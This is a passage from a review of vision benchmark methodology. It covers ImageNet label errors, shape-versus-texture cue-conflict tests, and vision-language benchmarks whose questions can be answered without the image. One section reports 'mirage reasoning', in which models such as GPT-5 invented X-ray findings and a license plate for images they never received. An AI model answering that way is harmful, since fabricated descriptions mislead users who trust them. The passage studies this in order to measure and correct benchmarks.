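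The sample is small, and the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on the 60 undecided photographs, but even 37% is well below 61%. Guo attributes the lower rate partly to the filter, which let the ResNet-50 choose among only 200 classes. But when Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's validation photographs, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. After the filtering, ImageNet-A's makers had also asked people to select clear photographs of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors.

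Volkov and colleagues used a different method and reached a less favourable view of ImageNet-A. They took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed, and counted how often the label contradicted both models. This happened for 14.80% of these images in ImageNet-A, against 2.57% for the same classes in ImageNet. They treat the excess as a lower bound on the number of extra label errors, assuming that the models behave consistently on both datasets. This assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a model got them wrong, since two models are more likely to make the same mistake on a difficult photograph.

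Guo also used two vision-language models to check the labels. Together, they identified only one of the 14 errors that the human annotator had found in ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-Hard has many more wrong labels. According to ReImageNet, 32% of the images in it that come from ImageNet have no correct label among their accepted answers. Yet when Guo rescored 103 models using only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places, and the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

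That small change is the net result of two larger ones. The best model gained credit for 26% of its original errors, which added about nine points, and lost credit for 13% of its original successes, which removed about eight. The original accuracy was nearly right because these scoring mistakes almost cancelled out. The ranking is still useful for choosing between models, but a researcher who studies individual failures to learn what is difficult for models will often be studying wrong labels.

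ReImageNet can also be wrong. It agrees with ReaL on whether the original label is right for 86% of the photographs, but because most labels are right, the two would agree on about 77% even if each marked the same number of errors at random. ReaL confirms only 3,008 of the 5,410 errors that ReImageNet reports, and ReaL reports 4,448 errors that ReImageNet does not.

Calling any particular label wrong based on one relabelling is therefore risky. The effect of filtering is much better supported, because it appears in both relabellings. According to ReaL, 69% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed have wrong labels, compared with 15.7% of the whole set.

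Guo used the agreement between the two relabellings to look for photographs that really are hard. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed each of 5,735 validation photographs, but only 444 of these show the recorded class and nothing else from ImageNet's list according to both relabellings. Another 36 models averaged 44% accuracy on these 444, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the full validation set.

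## Shape against texture: images with conflicting cues

A classifier can recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which, because both cues lead to "cat". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made images in which the cues disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.)

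They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories. They combined these into 1,280 images by style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200 with conflicting cues. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked one of 16 icons to say what it showed. Four networks classified the same images. The table counts only answers that matched one of the two cues.

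| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects by their overall shape, while networks trained on ImageNet rely mostly on local texture. They then rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its answers matched the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images. They inferred that the reliance on texture comes from the training data rather than the network's design, and that the retrained network had learned a "shape-based representation".

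Researchers still use the test to show that a new training method makes models more like people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the original formula, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a modified set of small images.

### What the percentage leaves out

The score, called shape bias, is

shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

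A model that makes 100 shape choices and 100 texture choices scores 50%, the same as a model that makes 600 of each. If the test has 1,200 images, the first model chooses neither the shape nor the texture category for 1,000 of them, while the second chooses one of the two for every image.

The score can also rise when a model gets worse. A model that makes 300 shape choices and 900 texture choices scores 25%. If it then loses most of its ability to recognise textures and makes only 300 texture choices, its score doubles to 50%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

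Geirhos and colleagues reported how often each observer's answer matched either cue, and noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Later users of the test often quote only the shape-bias percentage.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only the 16 categories. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30% when restricted to those categories. With all 1,000 labels available, the figures were 4% and 21%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 40% with the restriction and 16% without it, so the networks look even more dependent on texture when all labels are allowed.

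### How much of each cue the image contains

Treating shape bias as a measure of how a network recognizes images assumes that shape and texture are separable, that each image contains about as much of one as of the other, and that no other cue matters. It also assumes that the cue the network follows when the two conflict is the one it relies on in ordinary photographs.

The images are unbalanced because style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, covered the background with white and retested an ordinary ResNet-50.

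| Change to the images | Shape bias | Images classified by either cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

The same network goes from preferring texture to preferring shape without retraining. But 66% is no more its "true" shape bias than 21%, because a white background also makes the outline stand out, as Wolff and Wolff acknowledge. The last two rows also show a weakness of the formula, since shape bias rises slightly even though the share of images in which the network names the correct shape falls from 50% to about 38%.

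Wolff and Wolff think that networks rely on whichever cue gives the stronger signal. They trained small networks on artificial images that each combined two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They then tested the networks on new combinations, in which the two features belonged to different classes. The networks tended to classify by the feature that covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour, and swapping the sizes reversed which feature they relied on. A feature also had less influence if it varied more within its class, resembled the feature of another class or was missing from some of the training images. These images are simple patterns on a black background, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about photographs. The masked images are better evidence, because an ImageNet network responded to the amount of texture in them in much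 the same way.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the masking with 86 models, using a version of the score corrected for accuracy. Masking the background consistently raised shape bias, and for ordinary models the increase was about as large as the increase from training on repainted images.

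The cues are also not cleanly separated. A bottle has no distinctive surface like an animal's skin or fur, so Geirhos and colleagues used a picture of many bottles as the "bottle" texture. A network that labels the resulting image "bottle" may be recognising the shape of a small bottle. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that style transfer carries over colour along with texture.

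Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The human preference for shape may exist partly because people could not recognize many of the textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Even with balanced images, a conflict would show only which cue a model favours, which may reveal little about the cues it is able to use. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to seven other kinds of conflict in vision-language models, including pictures of one object with the name of another written across them. Asked which option best described the image, Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 6.6% of the time. When instructed to go by the text, it did so 98.7% of the time, which shows that it could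 read the words even though it rarely chose them by default.

Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy a model lost. They took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an eye or a handle, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
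- To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people also took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
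|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour, which a test of shape against texture would not measure.

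The contradiction with the 2018 paper is smaller than the titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with *global* shape, and on that comparison the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy without texture (20%) than without overall shape (17%). The large loss comes from the 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. Structure on that scale can count as shape or texture, depending partly on how the terms are defined. Burgert and colleagues themselves suggest that the older test may have detected a reliance on local shape.

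Their own test relies on the alterations being about equally strong, which is doubtful. On the scales they use to check their alterations, similar smoothing left 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The scales measure different things, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but a larger loss of accuracy could simply mean that more of the cue was removed. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which makes the image out-of-distribution. The choice of photographs may matter too, since most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations remove cues only partly and can introduce artefacts.

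### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, and find the combinations of these that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. The separation J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

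1 − J(altered) / J(original).

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the image and disrupted shape by stretching it smoothly but unevenly. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blurring than from the stretching. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

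But they changed the alterations as well as matching the damage. In the example settings they report without matching, a ResNet-50 already kept only 64% of its accuracy under the blur and 72% under the warping, and three of the other four networks showed the same pattern. The new alterations could therefore account for much of the reversal. A blur also softens the edges that define shape. One measure of shape fell to 57% of its original value under the blur, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from lost shape.

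The scale also has a weakness. Jiang and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the earlier measures of shape, although the object is just as recognisable. Their own measurements also record where in the image each pattern lies, so warping may raise the estimated damage more than it harms recognition, which would make networks look less dependent on shape than they are. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, photographs and measurements they used. Because the results change so easily, suppression tests have not yet settled which cue these networks rely on more.

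### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which never puts the two cues in the same image. Its shape images are white contours on black, and its texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. Each cue gets its own score, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the model's full list of predictions. A correct label in second place, for example, scores 1/2. With separate scores, a model that is bad at both cues no longer looks the same as one that is good at both.

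The images are also much easier to recognise. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Kim and colleagues divided the texture score by the sum of the texture and shape scores. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.49, which is nearly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

That balance depends on the choice of classes. The shapes come from ten classes with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, so comparing the two scores also means comparing different classes. No image contains both cues, so the ratio compares two abilities and does not show which cue a model would follow if they conflicted.

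To validate the test, Kim and colleagues scored 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and checked whether the results matched their expectations. Four kinds of training that they expected to increase the preference for shape did so. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny alterations designed to fool it, had no significant effect, as they expected. But when the classes were less distinctive, none of the four increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. Kim and colleagues see this as a reason to use distinctive classes. They may be right, but choosing classes on which the test meets expectations weakens the evidence that the expectations were correct.

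### What survives of the original claim

The best defence of the 2018 test is that people and networks saw the same images. Too much texture in the background can lower shape bias in both, but it cannot explain why people still chose shape. Geirhos and colleagues also checked that all four networks recognised every object and every texture before combining the two.

Burgert and colleagues object that the icons people clicked on resembled silhouettes and may have steered them towards shape. In a control experiment with the same images, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. This does not fully answer the objection, because the icons were still there and people may have failed to recognise the textures. But the suppression study used written names instead of icons, and when the texture was weakened,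 people lost 2% of their accuracy while the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. The finding that people depend less on texture than these older networks do is therefore well supported, although the gap between 95.9% and 17.2% is a poor measure of how much less.

The claim that training affects the preference also holds. The rise from 22% to 81% was measured with the same network design on the same test images, so the imbalance in the images cannot explain it. The conflict test does not establish the stronger claim that ImageNet networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture.

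It is also doubtful that the retrained network had learned to recognise whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues tested this ability with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 patches in different arrangements. One might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A pair counts as correct only if the model recognises both pictures. Local texture doesn't help to tell them apart, and ignoring texture is not enough to score well. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.7% of the pairs, while a transformer trained to match images with text managed 77.8%. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Much of the rise to 81% may therefore have come from the network learning to disregard texture, without getting much better at combining parts into a whole.

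## Vision-language benchmarks: questions answerable without the image

Tests of shape and texture only require a model to name an object, but vision-language models can answer many kinds of questions about an image. Their benchmarks pair each image with a question, a recorded answer and often a few answer options. Researchers treat high accuracy as evidence of visual understanding, which assumes that a model that answers correctly has used the image.

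The usual check is a blind run, in which the model gets the same question and options but no image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace it to VQA, an early benchmark whose creators published scores for models given only the question. Its successor, VQA v2, paired questions with two images that lead to different answers. A model without the images has to give the same answer for both, so it can be right about only one.

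*DatBench* (2026), an audit of 33 datasets, reports that models can answer over 70% of the questions in VQA v2 without the image. If every question were paired with two images that give it different answers, no single model should get much above 50% without seeing them. Either many questions lack such a pair, or the figure combines correct answers from several models.

Questions in some other benchmarks are harder to answer without the image. On the benchmark introduced in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowers models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about first-person recordings, reports that the language model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% without visual input, where guessing would give 25%. By contrast, the models in *HumanVQA* (2026) scored 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it.

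### Knowledge, patterns and leaks

A model can answer a question correctly without the image in several ways, and they call for different fixes. It may rely on general knowledge, as in Brown and colleagues' example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual size of refrigerators.

A model may also have learned regularities in the questions. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. A model that has learned these patterns can answer correctly without judging distances.

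Finally, the question and its answer may have leaked into the training data, though this is hard to prove. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that the same image often appears in several datasets with different questions, while a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated images. A match on the image or the text alone is therefore poor evidence of a leak.

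*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of the images in SLAKE, a medical benchmark, closely resembled figures in a public collection. When people checked the matches, they found the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients.

Researchers sometimes identify leaks by elimination. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 without images and set aside the correct answers that it could have worked out from the question. The paper treats the remaining correct answers, about 10% of one dataset and 5% of another, as suspected leaks. Some of these could be good guesses, so the paper presents the figures as a measure of risk, not proof.

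### Describing images that do not exist

A study published in March 2026 introduced the term "mirage reasoning" for answers in which a model describes an image it never received. Models received 200 questions about images, with no images attached. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray and reported nothing abnormal. Gemini-3-Pro reported the text of a Texas license plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

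To measure how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and they counted responses that did neither as mirages. Although the license plate is clearly invented, the overall counts may be too high, since *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that both of its automated judges overestimated the mirage rate compared with human labels.

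The researchers then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, leaving the prompts otherwise unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were gone.

That ratio gives credit for lucky guesses, a problem that Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, point out in such comparisons generally. They propose

(blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

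Suppose guessing gives 25% accuracy, and a model scores 40% with images and 30% without. Without images, the model keeps 75% of its accuracy but only a third of its accuracy above chance. In Ye and colleagues' tests, two benchmarks had similar simple ratios (0.83 and 0.85) but very different chance-corrected ratios (0.27 and 0.66).

The mirage study reports the number of correct answers given without the image for three benchmarks, so the same correction can be applied to them. MMMU-Pro contains university-level exam questions with four options each, while questions in MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have five. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's figures.

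| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
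| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, which is still a serious problem for benchmarks meant to measure vision. However, Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate model with images, also depended on them most. The study states that, for every combination of model and benchmark it tested, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By these counts, that is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, unless the counts come from a separate run.

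The study also examined ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a small language model, which has 3 billion parameters and cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and the human radiologists. The model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data are unlikely to have contained the answers. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. The radiologists had no such practice, so the comparison doesn't measure who reads X-rays better, but it shows that outscoring them on this benchmark is not evidence of skill with X-rays.

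### Telling the model to guess

The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. They infer that a model behaving as if it had an image can exploit hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. If so, tests that tell the model the image is missing underestimate how much of a benchmark is answerable from text.

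There are simpler explanations. The added instruction also required the model to write down its reasons, which may have affected its answers. The model may also have refused to choose an option because the image was missing, and a refusal counts as wrong. A test on one model is not enough to establish that the model has two separate ways of answering.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for more direct evidence inside two open models. It labels a response as mirage-like by comparing what the model writes with and without the image, then tries to predict that label from the model's internal signals. These signals predict the label better than the wording of the questions does. *Mirage Probes* concludes that some blind answers come from text patterns, while others come from false visual content that the model constructs internally. Rewriting the questions would fix only the first kind. The labels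 are a weak point, because a model may write much the same thing with and without the image when the image confirms what the question suggested.

### Removing every question that a model got right

The mirage study's remedy is a cleaning method called B-Clean:

1. Run all the models under comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove every question that at least one of them answered correctly.
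3. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

With three models, this removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
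| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean treats a correct blind answer as a sign that the question is compromised. But on a multiple-choice test, models are often right by luck. *DatBench* gives the formula for the chance that at least one of M models gets a question right by guessing at random among N options:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M.

If three models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. With five options, it is 49%. B-Clean would therefore discard more than half of a four-option benchmark even if no model could do better than guess without the image.

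This calculation assumes that the models guess independently. Real models' guesses are correlated, which lowers the figure. If all three models always made the same guess, the filter would remove only 25% of four-option questions and 20% of five-option ones. The blind scores suggest some overlap, because if the three models' successes had been independent, B-Clean would have removed about 85% of MMMU-Pro, 82% of MedXpertQA-MM and 79% of MicroVQA, all more than it did.

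Luck cannot explain everything, though. Discarding questions at random would leave accuracy with images about the same. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on MMMU-Pro did stay roughly the same, but on MicroVQA all three models fell by more than 40 points. The questions B-Clean removed from MicroVQA must have been much easier than those it kept.

On the MicroVQA questions that remain after filtering, models given the images score about as well as they would by guessing (20%). These questions may really test microscopy. But the filter also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong option and questions whose recorded answer is wrong, just as selecting the ImageNet photographs that models misclassify collects mislabelled ones. The low scores alone are not enough to tell which kind of question is more common.

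The study also reports that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, and interprets this as a sign that non-visual answers had inflated the original rankings. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout, while the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. After cleaning, they were only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, far too few to establish an order. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative.

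The researchers acknowledge that B-Clean does not catch every compromised question and that its scores are valid only for comparing the models that took part. They also caution that a high removal rate does not necessarily mean a benchmark is bad. They list leaks, hidden patterns and the prevalence of certain answers among the possible causes of a high rate, but do not mention lucky guesses.

### Gentler filters and stronger models

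Requiring more models to answer correctly without the image reduces the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if the models it tests average at least two thirds on it without the image. With three models guessing independently among four options, this rule would remove 16% of questions by chance, compared with 58% if one correct guess were enough. With more models, it would remove even fewer.

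Another method is to shuffle the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which studies legal exam questions without images, hides the question and puts the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores what the options say will then be right a quarter of the time on average. This exposes a model that favours option A, but not one that always picks the longest option, which would get the same questions right in every order, some of them by luck.

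The same paper found that, whatever the threshold, filtering with one model can leave questions that another model answers correctly without seeing them. Its researchers filtered the exam until the filtering model scored only 20.4% with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly. A low blind score from a weak model is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can't be answered blind. This includes *SuperMemory-VQA*'s result with Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-8B may have missed clues that a stronger model would find.

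### Training on the test set

A blind run shows what a model can already answer from the text. Brown and colleagues wanted to find out what it could learn to answer, so they developed the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Split the benchmark's questions into five groups.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and answers in four of the groups.
3. Test it on the fifth group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
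4. Compare the result with the same model's score before this training.

The model never trains on the questions used to score it, so any gain has to come from patterns that the questions share rather than from memorised answers. The scores below are the average probability that the model assigned to the correct option or, for questions with a numerical answer, a measure of how close its answer was.

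| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, which makes patterns more likely. MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed, does not use templates. The probe learned almost nothing on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU without the images comes mostly from knowledge.

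The probe can also distinguish benchmarks that look equally safe in a blind run. Before training, the model scored near 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

These gains depend on the details of the test. On CV-Bench, the gain ranges from about 13 to 18 points, depending on the scoring rule and the run. On MMMU, counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities gives a gain of 5.4 points. A small gain is only a lower limit, because a better probe might detect patterns that this one missed. Splitting questions about the same scene across groups could make the groups less independent, but keeping those questions together reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

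The probe learns from the correct answers, which a model does not see during the test, so a large gain does not prove that any published score is inflated. But models can learn the same patterns from similar training questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them.

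### Pruning against random removal

Brown and colleagues then removed the most predictable questions. Removing half of a test can change the scores no matter which questions are removed, so they compared the result with removing questions at random. They measured the gap between the fine-tuned video model's scores with and without the videos.

| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Gap in points |
|---|---|
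| None | 12.4 |
| 54% at random | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| 54% chosen automatically, within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54% chosen with handwritten rules | 16.7 |

The handwritten rules lowered the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with the videos from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap between them from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The gap barely changed for models whose blind scores were already low. The rules also changed what the benchmark measures, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The researchers did not rerun their probe to check the smaller set for new patterns.

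On MMMU, pruning did no better than removing questions at random. Pruning 100 questions increased another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the 4.6 to 8.8 range from 1,000 random removals. This fits the finding that MMMU has few patterns to remove, but Brown and colleagues consider it a weak test because the same model's gap also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench.

### A permutation test on MMStar

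MMStar's creators selected its 1,500 four-option questions because they seemed to require the image. They dropped candidates that language models could answer without it and reviewed the rest by hand. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) tested this selection by running three models with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same both times.

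Some ties happen by chance. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues used a permutation test:

1. For each question, record which models were right with the image and which were right without it.
2. Keep the results with images in place, and shuffle the blind results among the questions. Move all three models' blind results for a question together.
3. Count the questions on which average accuracy is now the same with and without the image.
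4. Repeat this 999 times and average the counts.
5. Subtract that average from the real count.

A small example shows why this works. A model answers the first three of four questions correctly with the images, but only the first without them. The images make no difference on the first question, which is right both times, or on the fourth, which is wrong both times, so the real share of ties is 50%. If the results without images are shuffled, the one correct answer is equally likely to fall on any question. If it falls on one of the first three, two of the four questions are again tied. If it falls on the fourth, none are. The expected share is therefore ¾ × 50%, or 37.5%, and the excess is 12.5 points.

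Shuffling preserves each model's blind accuracy and any tendency of the models to succeed on the same questions. It breaks only the link between a question's blind result and its result with the image. On MMStar, the shuffled data averaged 17.0%, 3.2 points below the real figure. None of the 999 shuffles reached the real figure, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The excess of ties is small, and it may not come from questions answerable without the image. A model will fail a very hard mathematics problem with or without the diagram, and such failures alone can produce more ties than expected from shuffling. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where models could use knowledge instead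 of the image, but where difficulty could also produce ties.

*HumanVQA* uses a stricter shuffle for a different purpose, to test whether models make the same mistakes as people under particular viewing conditions. It exchanges results only between questions that were about equally hard for people and had the same outcome without the image. A similar restriction on human difficulty would make the MMStar result easier to interpret, because results on hard questions would be exchanged only with results on other hard questions.

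Refusals also affect the count. They are scored as wrong answers, so a question can seem to need the image only because the model declined to guess. Without images, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Leaving out gpt-5-nano raised the excess from 3.2 to 7.7 points. An excess is therefore well supported for these models, but its size depends heavily on which models are included.

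### Where yes-or-no questions defeat the audit

Degtiarev and colleagues ran the same audit on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes-or-no questions built around visual illusions and misleading expectations. Its creators had labelled which questions depend on the image and which use it only as a supplement. If the audit worked, the image should have helped more on the questions labelled as depending on it.

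A random question that depends on the image showed a larger gain than a random supplementary one only 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. The overall excess was still clear at 5.4 points, and it was larger for the supplementary questions, as expected. The question-level comparison probably failed because a blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half of the time. Shuffling can correct the total for lucky guesses, but it cannot identify which questions were guessed correctly, and three models are too few to average out the luck.

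In yes-or-no tests, it also matters how researchers remove the image. *Seeing without Looking* tested seven models on 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. The models were right 89% to 98% of the time with the photographs and 47% to 51% of the time with a black image instead. With the black image, four of the seven answered "no" to every question, although "unknown" was also an option. As in the deletion test, a black image is still an image, and "no" is the correct answer about it because it contains no dog or chair, so these four models may well have been using the image rather than guessing.

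### Needing the image and using it

A model that can answer a question correctly without the image does not need it, but may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, a radiologist may guess a diagnosis from the patient's history and still rely on the scan for the final answer.

Ye and colleagues trained a vision-language model on geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a plain grey rectangle. When they tested it with the real diagrams, its accuracy had risen by 12.5 points, about half of the 23.8 points gained by a model trained with them. It gained only 3.2 points when they removed the diagrams from the test as well. Most of its improvement therefore depended on seeing the diagrams during the test, even though it had learned nothing from diagrams in this training.

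Ye and colleagues test more directly whether a model uses the image by returning to pairs of images with different answers. In one task, the question names a point in a plot, such as K8, and asks for its coordinate. K8 might have an x-coordinate of −1 in one plot and 6 in the other, and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that ignores the plots and always gives its most likely answer scores zero, because it gives the same answer for both. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored zero on the pairs.

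Success on such pairs is good evidence that a model used the image, but reading coordinates is a narrow skill, and a model that has it may still be bad at reading X-rays. But the pairs can reveal changes that an ordinary benchmark misses. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on geometry problems with the real diagrams for 400 steps, in two runs. Its accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other, while its score on the pairs fell from 45.5% to about 41% in both.

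## Average accuracy: whose photographs are in the test set

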